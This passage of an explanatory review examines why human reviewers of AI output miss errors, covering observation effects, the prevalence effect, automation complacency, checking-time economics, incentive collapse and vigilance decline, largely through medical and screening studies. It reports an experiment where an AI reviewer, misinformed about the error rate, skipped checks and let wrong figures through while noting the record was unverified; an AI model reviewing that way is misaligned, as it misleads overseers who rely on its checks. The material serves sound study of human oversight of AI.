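| Wards | 78.1% | 50.3% | 27.8 |
| Outpatient clinics | 64.7% | 24.1% | 40.6 |

Nurses would be 16 points ahead of physicians in an open audit, but physicians were slightly ahead in the secret observations. If observation affects groups of AI reviewers as unevenly, a study could be wrong about which group catches more errors, as well as about their detection rates.

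Part of the gap may come from the observers. Their training was nearly identical, but the official observers were hospital staff who chose their own times, while the students relied on memory and were paid $0.30 per observation. Electronic records avoid some of these problems. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Hagel and colleagues in which hand-rub dispensers logged 21 uses an hour with an observer present and 8 without one. The observers might have picked busier hours, but that pattern would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference.

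A study of malaria treatment in Tanzania found a much smaller effect. *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews* (Leurent, Reyburn and colleagues, 2016) used a trial in which interviewers questioned patients outside 18 health facilities on two randomly chosen days a week. The interviewers told the staff when they were there. The researchers compared the clinics' own records for days with and without interviews, covering 19,579 consultations.

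Staff recorded a malaria test result in 20.6% of consultations on interview days and 18.4% on other days. They prescribed malaria drugs despite a negative test to 8.4% of patients on interview days and 9.8% on other days. For patients with no recorded test, the figures were 2.4% and 2.6%. All three measures were better on interview days, but none of the differences was statistically significant after adjustment.

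This design is stronger than the hand-washing study's in one respect, because it compared the same clinics on days chosen largely at random. However, staff knew that a research assistant photographed their registers, including the test results, every few weeks, so even the days without interviews involved some observation. The comparison may therefore understate the difference between being observed and not being observed at all. It also relies on what staff wrote down, and they recorded about two more consultations a day when the interviewers were present.

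Reviews of the wider literature haven't established how large the effect is. McCambridge and colleagues found 19 studies designed to measure it, 12 of which had some statistically significant evidence of an effect. Eight studies tested direct observation or awareness of being studied and could be combined. Their pooled odds ratio was 1.21, which would raise a rate of 50% to about 55%. But the studies' methods and results varied so much that McCambridge and colleagues rejected the idea of a single effect and called for new concepts. Their review included a randomised trial by Van Rooyen and colleagues, which found no difference. Its participants were researchers acting as peer reviewers, a task closer to checking AI output than handwashing is.

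Berkhout and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 1.41 across 15 primary care studies, but the ratio was 1.79 in the seven weaker studies and 1.04 in the eight better ones. Starting from 50%, these would mean increases to 64% and 51%. Much of the apparent effect could therefore be bias, such as differences between people who agree to take part in research and people who don't. The analysis left out studies on hospital wards, including the hand-washing ones, so it doesn't show that the large gaps found there are spurious.

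Nearly all of this research measures whether people did something, not whether they noticed something. Staff who know they are being observed can choose to wash their hands. Reviewers can likewise choose to open a file or spend longer on it, but they can't choose to notice an error.

### Reviewers who didn't know there was a test

In covert tests with AI output, reviewers don't know they are being observed and get no hint that there is something to catch. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, submitted exam answers written entirely by AI in five undergraduate psychology modules at a British university. The markers, who didn't know about the test, failed to detect 94% of the AI submissions and graded them on average half a grade boundary higher than those of real students.

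A detection rate of 6% is far below the rate of around half that is common in experiments with planted errors, but most of that gap probably has nothing to do with awareness. Markers mainly judge quality, and an AI-written answer can be good, so there may have been nothing wrong on the page to find. Some markers may also have kept suspicions to themselves because accusing a student is a serious step. The experiment shows that detection can be very low when qualified people are doing their normal work and nobody has told them to look for AI-written scripts. It can't show how much awareness would have helped, because it had no group of markers who knew that some scripts were AI-written.

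Anthropic's test of command approval falls between the covert and open designs because its testers knew about the evaluation but not what it was testing. Knowing about it evidently wasn't enough to make them vigilant, though their detection rate of 13.6% might have been even lower if they hadn't known.

### How far to discount a study's detection rate

Of the three kinds of awareness, knowing what to look for has the best support as a cause of better error detection. Parsons and colleagues varied it directly and found that it increased sensitivity, and the radiologists' results suggest the same. The warning about deepfakes mainly made people flag more, which would also raise a detection rate but with more false alarms. These experiments support lowering the detection rates reported by studies that tell reviewers what to look for, but none involved people checking AI output for ordinary mistakes,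 so they don't show how much to lower them.

The case that observation improves error detection is weaker and mostly indirect. Observation probably helps by getting people to look at things they would otherwise skip. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers caught 39% of the hidden defects in the changes they opened. At that rate, if observation affected whether they opened a change as much as it affected hand washing, they would open 78% of changes when observed and 55% otherwise, and would catch 30% and 21% of all defects. The difference would disappear if they opened every change in both cases and observation didn't affect how carefully they read.

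None of these studies separates the wish to please from the other two. When researchers say they are interested in errors, that wish would probably raise the detection rate, but it could lower the rate if participants think the researchers are proud of their AI.

The closest thing to a measurement of this effect in AI review is the rise in detection between the two rounds of *Looks Fine to Me*, though an unknown part of that rise came from practice. Kaufman and Murali asked directly about each assertion, which was a stronger prompt, so their 49% detection rate is more likely to overestimate than underestimate how often programmers notice a wrong assertion while busy with something else.

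## Why do reviewers miss more errors when the AI is rarely wrong?

Kaufman and Murali's programmers also encountered errors far more often than people who review AI output at work usually do. Research on other search tasks, such as luggage checks and cancer screening, suggests that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

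### Searching for rare things

The effect became widely known through an experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005. Volunteers looked for tools in pictures that imitated the overlapping shapes of X-rayed luggage. Kunar (2022) reports in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that they missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

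Older vigilance experiments had found that people overlook rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly. Here each picture stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered, much as a draft email or a file of code does. False alarms fell as misses rose, as Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. When targets became very common, people missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. A study in which nearly every item is faulty may therefore exaggerate detection even more than one in which half are.

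Wolfe and Van Wert attributed the effect to two changes in behaviour. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner, and they adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they need stronger evidence before they report a target. Kunar cites support for both. Rich and colleagues found that people made fewer eye movements when targets were rare, and more often failed to look at the target at all. In several other experiments, people's criterion became stricter.

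In code review, someone who quits early never reaches the faulty line, while someone with a strict criterion for flagging errors reads it, finds it a little odd and lets it go. Encouraging people to voice small doubts might help the second reviewer but wouldn't help the first.

Habit also explains some of the misses. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that people who almost always answer "absent" start pressing that key automatically, much as Anthropic suspects its users approve by reflex. But other researchers removed these automatic keypresses from the data and still found more misses when targets were rare, so asking reviewers to confirm their answers would probably catch only some of the missed errors.

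Researchers agree less on how much each cause contributes. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* concerns displays that keep changing, which is closer to watching an agent while it runs than to reading a finished file. Early quitting doesn't explain the misses in those displays. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays and attributed most of the misses to attention drifting from the task. In *You shall not pass*, where people checked for fake identity documents, rarity clearly shifted the criterion for reporting a mismatch but had a much smaller effect on how well people could tell a match from a mismatch.

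Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes people labelling sets of images in which the share containing the target ranged from 10% to 90%. Both individuals and groups, whose members' judgements the researchers combined, missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets were rarer. Groups mostly did better than individuals, but not on misses at 10% prevalence, where individuals in one version of the study already missed more than half the targets. When reviewers miss errors that often, a majority vote can miss even more. For example, if seven reviewers each have a 55% chance of missing an error, independently of each other, the majority misses it 61% of the time.

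### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Volunteers searching for pictures of tools have no training and little at stake. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) ran the most important test with professionals, reported in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. They chose 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names and records, and slipped them into an American hospital's routine screening over nine months.

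Cancer normally appears in about 0.3% of screening mammograms. Adding the test cases raised this to about 1%, which the researchers thought was too small a change to affect anyone's behaviour. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience read the mammograms, and each test case went to just one of them. All had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising an inserted case. They learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final report of an abnormality.

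Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. Half of the cases now contained cancer, and the six knew that this was a study.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, a statistically significant difference. They wrongly recalled 20% of the healthy patients in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but that difference was not statistically significant. Of the 15 cancers the radiologists missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers and the other eight by at least one, so the evidence was visible in the images.

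These rates are enough to estimate sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c). Rearranging the formulas for hits and false alarms gives d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z is the inverse of Φ. For the laboratory rates, z(0.88) is 1.175 and z(0.27) is −0.613, so d′ is 1.79 and c is −0.28.

| | Laboratory, 50% cancers | Clinic, about 1% cancers |
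|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 12% | 30% |
| Healthy patients recalled | 27% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 1.37 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.28 | 0.16 |

The radiologists leaned towards recalling patients in the laboratory and slightly against it in the clinic. If only the criterion (c) had changed, misses would have risen from 12% to about 23%. If only sensitivity (d′) had changed, they would have risen to about 17%. The stricter criterion therefore accounts for more of the rise in misses, and the evidence for it is also stronger. If every reading is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in c runs from about 0.1 to 0.7. The interval for the change in d′ runs from a fall of 1.0 to a rise of 0.2, so sensitivity may not have changed.

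It is less clear that rarity caused the difference. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in much more than the number of cancers. They couldn't raise the clinic's prevalence to 50% without the radiologists noticing immediately, and a laboratory session at 1% would have required thousands of normal cases. They think motivation is an unlikely explanation because, if anything, people should try harder with patients who seem real. They also point out that more misses with fewer false alarms is the usual pattern when targets become rare.

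That argument covers effort but not consequences. A false alarm in the clinic means more tests for a frightened patient, whereas one in the laboratory has no effect on a patient. For that reason alone, a radiologist could reasonably recall more cases in the laboratory, which would produce the same shift in the criterion whatever the prevalence. Knowing that it was a study may also have contributed to the gap. The gap of 18 percentage points is best taken as the combined effect of moving from a test session to real work. Employers want to know that combined effect, but it shouldn't be used in a calculation as the effect of prevalence, with a further deduction for awareness.

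Laboratory experiments can vary prevalence on its own. When Gur and colleagues did this with radiologists, they found no difference in the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lenient. The area is the chance that a random abnormal case looks more suspicious than a random normal one. This result doesn't contradict the finding, because the area measures how well people tell the two apart whatever their criterion, and it can stay the same while misses double. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence as a criterion shift would produce.

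In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues changed only what radiologists believed about prevalence. Three groups, 22 people in all, read the same 30 chest X-rays after being told different figures for how many were abnormal. The researchers found no significant effect on the same kind of curve. With about seven people in each group, they could have missed a modest effect, but the result agrees with Gur's. Prevalence probably affects experts' readiness to object more than their skill.

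Wolfe reports similar effects among specialists reading cervical cancer tests and among newly trained airport screeners. He suggests that rarity might account for perhaps half of the cancers that screening misses. He also reports that most attempts to correct the effect in the laboratory failed, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect particularly stubborn. One method did seem to help, in which people had a burst of practice with many targets and full feedback, then did the real task with few targets and no feedback. A typical experiment on AI oversight resembles the practice burst but leaves out the real task that follows.

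There is little evidence from AI review itself. Anthropic's testers missed most of the rare dangerous commands, while five of six physicians removed the one fabrication in their discharge notes. Neither study had a comparison group that saw many errors, so we can't tell whether the results reflect how rare the errors were or how hard they were to spot.

### Trust in a machine that is usually right

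The prevalence effect occurs even when no machine is involved. Someone reviewing AI output also forms an opinion of the AI, and that opinion tends to improve after a long run of good work. Researchers who study pilots and plant operators call the poor monitoring that can result "automation complacency."

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse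 at catching its failures than those whose routine varied.

The result isn't simply that good automation makes people careless, since the constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor. Predictability seems to matter too. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Parasuraman and Manzey's later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise links complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

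Most experiments on AI review leave out competing tasks and long runs of correct output. Participants generally have one thing to do, whereas a developer may approve commands while writing something else, and a physician answers messages between patients. Participants also have little time to build trust before they see an error. If errors fall at random and a share q of items is wrong, a reviewer sees on average (1 − q)/q correct items before the first error. That is one item when half are wrong, three or four at the 22% error rate in Biro and colleagues' patient messages, and 99 when one in a hundred is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment is an exception because it opened with a run of correct suggestions. Even short runs may matter, since *Looks Fine to Me* offers weak evidence that one uneventful task undoes the care prompted by a visible failure.

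Radiology had a similar problem with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Kunar notes that researchers usually tested it on sets with many cancers, and that it brought little benefit in real screening despite US spending that reached an estimated $400 million a year. Her earlier experiments suggest one reason. Untrained volunteers who learned to search mammograms for rare cancers found more of them when the software marked the right place, but missed many more when it marked the wrong place or nothing. Drew and colleagues found that a wrong mark hurt performance more when targets were rare. Other factors may also have limited the software's benefit, but its evaluators could hardly have seen this problem in sets where cancers were common.

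Delaying the AI's output may help reviewers miss fewer errors. In one of Kunar's experiments, volunteers missed fewer cancers overall when they searched each image before the software's marks appeared, and false alarms didn't increase. When the marks were optional, volunteers asked for them in only 34% of trials.

### When checking less makes sense

Evans and colleagues say the tendency to miss more errors when they are rare is probably adaptive in most of life, because people are usually wise to doubt that they have seen something very unusual.

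In signal detection theory, a reviewer who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad should flag an item only when it is more likely wrong than right. The best criterion is then ln((1 − p)/p)/d′, where p is the prevalence of errors and ln is the natural logarithm. This is zero at 50% prevalence. At 1% prevalence, a reviewer with the radiologists' laboratory sensitivity (d′) of 1.79 should use a criterion of 2.57, and would then catch only 5% of the errors.

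Radiologists in the clinic were much less strict than that, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall. At the usual prevalence of 0.3%, their criterion of 0.16 would be ideal if a miss were about 270 times as bad as a false alarm. Whether 30% is too many cancers to miss depends partly on whether a miss is worse than that.

Time is the other thing a reviewer can save. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, analyses how long it pays to check an AI draft, using search theory that Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

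s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The first minutes are the most productive, and each further minute catches the same fraction of whatever remains. With a κ of 5 minutes, five minutes of checking catch 63% of errors and ten minutes catch 86%.

Let q be the share of drafts with an error, R the minutes needed to repair an error that the reviewer finds, and c the minutes that an escaped error costs someone later. After V minutes of checking, one more minute has a chance of about (q/κ)e^(−V/κ) of turning up an error, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Checking is worth continuing as long as the expected saving exceeds the minute spent. Setting the two equal gives the best checking time:

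V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

The threshold q† ("q dagger") is the error rate below which any checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error loses 600 minutes, so q† is 5/590, or 0.85%. When the reviewer checks for the optimal time, the detection rate is 1 − q†/q, where q is the AI's error rate.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Detection rate | Escaped-error rate |
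|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 98% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The same sensible reviewer would catch 98% of errors in a study where half the drafts were wrong, but only 15% in a job where one in a hundred was. An employer who relied on the study's figure would greatly overestimate the detection rate on the job. Until the AI becomes good enough to leave unchecked, improving it makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the share of drafts with an uncaught error stays at 0.85%.

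These figures illustrate the logic and aren't forecasts. The formula assumes that reviewers will find any error given enough time, but most of Kaufman and Murali's programmers missed the wrong assertion about lists, and an extra ten minutes might not have helped them. The formula also leaves out false alarms. Lijo tried other detection curves and found that, with them, the escaped-error rate drifts as the AI improves. If reviewers stop at the first error they find, the rate is 0.84% when 2% of drafts are wrong and 0.60% when 30% are.

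A more serious weakness is that reviewers have to know how often the AI is wrong. Lijo shows that if they underestimate the error rate tenfold but still check a little, ten times as many errors escape. In the example, they save about 12 minutes on each draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. If they overestimate the error rate tenfold, they lose only about 7 minutes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise treats workers' misjudgement of an AI's ability as one factor in whether a better AI improves joint work.

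Reviewers at work are likely to make the more harmful mistake of underestimating the error rate, because they notice the errors they catch and rarely hear about the ones they miss. In the 2% row of the table, a reviewer who starts with the right belief catches 58% of the errors, and so sees one in about 1.2% of drafts. If they take that for the true rate, they cut their checking from about 4 minutes to 90 seconds and catch 26% of the errors. They then see errors in only 0.5% of drafts, which is below the threshold, so they stop checking. In this extension of the example, anyone who learns only from their own catches eventually stops checking unless the true error rate is above 3.4%, four times the rate below which stopping makes sense. Complaints and breakdowns would correct the belief in some jobs, though perhaps months later.

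Measuring the AI's true error rate takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, an organisation would have to audit 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors.

Lijo tested part of this by having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs written by another AI. Each brief contained nine figures, which the reviewer could look up one at a time in company filings. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking every figure was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

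When the AI reviewer was given the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it almost always checked either everything or nothing. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three quarters of the briefs. At 10% or higher, it checked everything. Lijo then told it that 3% of briefs were wrong when 30% actually were. It checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Warning it to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the record unverified but still checked nothing.

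All of the escaped errors came from figures that the AI reviewer hadn't looked up. Whenever it looked at a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. Lijo says that the experiment isn't direct evidence about people, and people clearly differ from the AI here, since some programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* produced evidence of a defect and didn't recognise it. A person may also not know what an escaped error costs, while the AI was told the cost in its instructions.

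### Paying people to keep looking

In the calculation above, the reviewer cares about all the harm a missed error causes. Often that harm falls on a patient, a customer or another department, and the reviewer bears only the effort of checking. An employer can try to correct for this with pay, but doing so becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative.

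When the AI is rarely wrong, a bonus for correct outputs gives reviewers less reason to check. In the setup of *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), the final output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer fails to catch it. Suppose the employer pays a bonus for every correct final output, an extra minute of checking raises the reviewer's chance of catching an error by ten percentage points, and the reviewer wants at least 50 cents for that minute. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the extra minute makes a correct output only one percentage point more likely, so the bonus has to be at least $50. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $500, and the reviewer collects it on nearly every item, whether or not they check.

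*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves a more general version. If pay depends only on the observed accuracy of the work, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. Paying people for catching errors the employer has planted would avoid this, because the employer decides how common those errors are. Without such payments, Bastani and Cachon argue, a rational organisation may delay adopting a better AI, let the AI work unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps its reviewers engaged.

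They assume that people will stay vigilant if rewarded enough. A visual search experiment, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, supports this only in part. Unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones faster and more accurately than equal rewards did. But when reward and prevalence favored different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect.

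## Does detection decline over a long session?

Even a well-paid reviewer with a sensible criterion may miss more as the hours pass. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. If it affects people who check AI output, a half-hour study could overestimate how much they catch over a full shift. The decrement is one of the best-known effects in laboratory psychology, but the largest study of experts doing their ordinary work found no significant evidence of it.

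### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Research Council, reports that the operators were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard, but missed more signals the longer they had been on watch.

Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with a device that imitated the sweep of a radar display. A pointer like a clock hand moved around a plain white face in small, equal steps, about one a second. Occasionally, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps at once. For two hours, the participant's only job was to press a button whenever they noticed a double jump. Each one was over in a moment, so anyone who had looked away couldn't go back and check.

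Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the remaining hour and a half. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came within the first 15. The size of the decline varied. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since Mackworth, includes results from three laboratories where signals came about 30 times an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two.

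Mackworth also found that he could reduce or remove the decline by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how they were doing. Urging them to pay attention had no effect.

### Why people start to miss things

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes two older, opposing explanations for the decline. According to the overload account, watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them. In support of this, the decline tends to be steeper when the task is more demanding or the observer is short of sleep. According to the underload account, the work is so monotonous that people start doing it mindlessly or thinking about something else. Participants do report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and making the task more varied or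 engaging can help.

Some newer theories assume that mental resources stay constant and attribute the decline to how people use them. In one, the mind wanders by default, and people gradually lose the control needed to prevent it. In another, people weigh the benefit of continuing against the other things they could be doing, though not necessarily consciously. An observer who has seen nothing for twenty minutes has little reason to think the next minute will be worth the effort.

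In signal detection terms, the extra misses could come from a loss of sensitivity (d′), a stricter criterion (c) or both. Researchers have disagreed about this since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found only a change in criterion and Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. In 1977 Swets reported that the criterion consistently became stricter, while sensitivity fell in only some experiments, by around 20%. But in 1995 See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority.

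Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that a change in criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity when false alarms are very rare. Suppose an observer's sensitivity (d′) stays at 4 while their criterion rises from 1 to 1.5. Their detection rate falls from 84% to 69%, and their false-alarm rate from 0.13% to 0.02%. With a hundred non-signals in each half of the session, the researchers would probably see no false alarms. If they enter a small false-alarm rate, say 0.5%, for both halves, they get a d′ of 3.6 for the first and 3.1 for the second. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that some reported losses are artefacts of this kind, or come from short lapses in which people don't respond to anything, but denies that all of them can be explained this way.

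Craig proposed that people adopt a stricter criterion because they start a session expecting more signals than there are, and respond less often as they learn the true rate. His analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation, which has little to do with tiredness and is closely related to the prevalence effect. It implies that part of the decline in a laboratory session is an adjustment that an experienced reviewer made long ago. Someone who has checked AI output for a year already knows how seldom it is wrong, while a participant in a short study may finish before learning this.

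### Tasks that make the decline larger

The decline is usually larger when events come quickly, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. It is also larger when signals are faint. Signals are easier to catch the longer they last, up to about four seconds. People also perform worse when they are uncertain when or where a signal will appear.

The decline also depends on whether the task relies on memory. An observer may see two lights together and judge whether one is dimmer, or see one light at a time and compare it with a remembered standard. In the 1970s, Parasuraman and Davies found that sensitivity declined only when people had to rely on memory and events came about every 2.5 seconds or faster. See and colleagues later found declines in more kinds of task, but the largest were still in those where people had to quickly compare sights or sounds with a remembered standard.

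Changes of pace during a session can also reduce detection. Krulewitz and colleagues found that people switched from a slow stream of events to a fast one then detected fewer signals than people who had watched the fast stream throughout. Overseers might face a similar switch when an AI agent takes few actions for an hour and then many at once, though the experiment did not involve AI.

Evidence on how task complexity affects the decline in detection is inconsistent. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their detection began to fall almost immediately. Adams and colleagues had people monitor 6 to 36 sources and saw little or no decline over several hours, although participants missed many signals throughout.

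Two features of a task seem to protect people from a decline in detection. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals remain until the observer responds. Letting people set the pace or take rests can also improve their performance.

### Limits of attention or a badly designed job

In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) argue that human attention may have biological limits that training, motivation and better displays can't remove. They cite a scoping review that found performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. Lifeguards' detection started to fall after as little as five minutes, and it fell even among experienced lifeguards. Sharpe and colleagues say that passively watching an automated system for rare failures may be the worst possible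 fit for human attention.

Sharpe and colleagues also report very large effects in the scoping review, with partial eta squared often above 0.70, and conclude that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. This overstates the result, because partial eta squared leaves out variation from other sources, such as lasting differences between people. Some of their other evidence concerns night shifts and poor sleep, which can harm attention regardless of session length. They themselves say that whether attention has a hard limit remains an open question.

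Hancock (2013), in *In search of vigilance*, attributes the vigilance decrement to the task. He compares it to an iatrogenic disease, one caused by medical treatment. He argues that people forced to watch a dull display adapt appropriately by giving it less attention. On this view, it makes little sense to fault them, and the remedy is to design work that doesn't require enforced monitoring.

Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar failures happen outside the laboratory. Drivers of automated cars become worse at detecting critical events over time, and so do people doing surveillance and military monitoring. This is good evidence that the decrement isn't confined to the laboratory, but weaker evidence against Hancock's main argument, because someone supervising an automated car also has to watch at a pace they didn't choose. A better test is a long, repetitive job with rare targets in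 which people control the pace and can stop when they like.

### A million women's mammograms

In England's breast screening programme, two experts examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed a year of this work at 46 centres, covering 1,069,566 women and 360 experts. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women. Another 2,046 developed symptoms and were diagnosed with cancer within three years. The researchers counted these cancers as missed, though some may not have been visible at the time of screening.

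The screening software recorded the time of every decision. The researchers treated 20 minutes without a decision as a break and numbered each case by its position since the expert's last break, up to the 200th. The median reading time was 36 seconds. At that pace, 200 cases take two hours, as long as Mackworth's sessions.

Neither the number of cancers found per thousand women nor the detection rate changed significantly over the 200 cases. Recalls fell and reading got faster:

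| Position since last break | Women recalled | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Experts recalled fewer women as they went on, which meant fewer false alarms, since most recalled women turn out not to have cancer. In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls. A break partly reversed the decline. Experts initially recalled about 5% of women after at least eight hours away and about 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more.

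Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that the experts' criterion became stricter during a session while their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same. A stricter criterion would ordinarily mean more missed cancers, but the experts start out recalling women very readily, so a slightly stricter one may mainly exclude women with minimal signs, few of whom have cancer.

### Reading the same cases backwards

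Recalls could also fall if the women early in each list simply looked more suspicious than the later ones. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could check this because their data came from a randomised trial with a different purpose. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014) set out the trial's plan in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. Two experts usually read each batch of 30 to 50 women in the same order. If their attention flagged towards the end, both would be at their worst for the same women. Having one expert read the batch in reverse should then help the pair catch more cancers between them.

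A computer randomly assigned each batch to be read by both experts in the same order or in opposite orders. In some of the same-order batches, both experts read in reverse, so an expert reading in reverse couldn't tell which group the batch belonged to. The order made no difference to how many cancers the pairs found, which suggests that any decline within a batch was small.

In the opposite-order batches, one expert read the mammograms from first to last and the other from last to first. If the mammograms at the start of the batch had looked more suspicious, recalls would have fallen during the batch for the expert reading forwards and risen for the one reading backwards. Recalls fell for both, and both experts read faster as the batch went on. The comparison covers more than half a million women's mammograms in each direction.

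The pattern could also have arisen because the experts who chose long sessions were naturally quicker and recalled fewer women. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only sessions of at least a given length, and the pattern remained.

The researchers plotted the forward and backward comparison only up to the 60th case, so it provides little evidence about the second hour. Experts could also stop when they wanted to. If they tended to take a break when their attention slipped, the late cases come mostly from days when they felt able to continue. People with a fixed quota might do worse.

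"No significant change" is also compatible with a modest decline. For every five further cases, the estimated odds of finding a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over a session of 200 cases, or 40 such steps, the best estimate is that the odds fell by about 8% (0.998^40 ≈ 0.92), and the interval runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%. The result makes a steep decline like those in the clock experiments unlikely for this kind of work, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

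### Other studies of real work

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, but knew of only four earlier studies that had looked for it in real work. A 1944 report on radar found a decline after 30 minutes among operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft, but barely described its methods. A later study mixed simulated signals into live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 radar operators. In a third study, airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks found as many simulated threats as colleagues on the usual 20-minute shifts. Screeners' detection declined over time only when images appeared quickly.

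The fourth study is the closest comparison. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway's breast screening programme. They estimated that radiologists caught 88.6% of cancers at the 10th reading after a break and 82.4% at the 300th, and that false alarms also fell. The table adds d′ and c, calculated from those rates with the formulas used earlier for the American mammograms.

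| Position since last break | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Nearly all of the fall in detection comes from the stricter criterion, because sensitivity hardly changed. The radiologists also read faster, with the median time falling from 35 seconds at the 10th position to 23 at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimate that this faster reading accounts for about 17% of the fall in cancers found.

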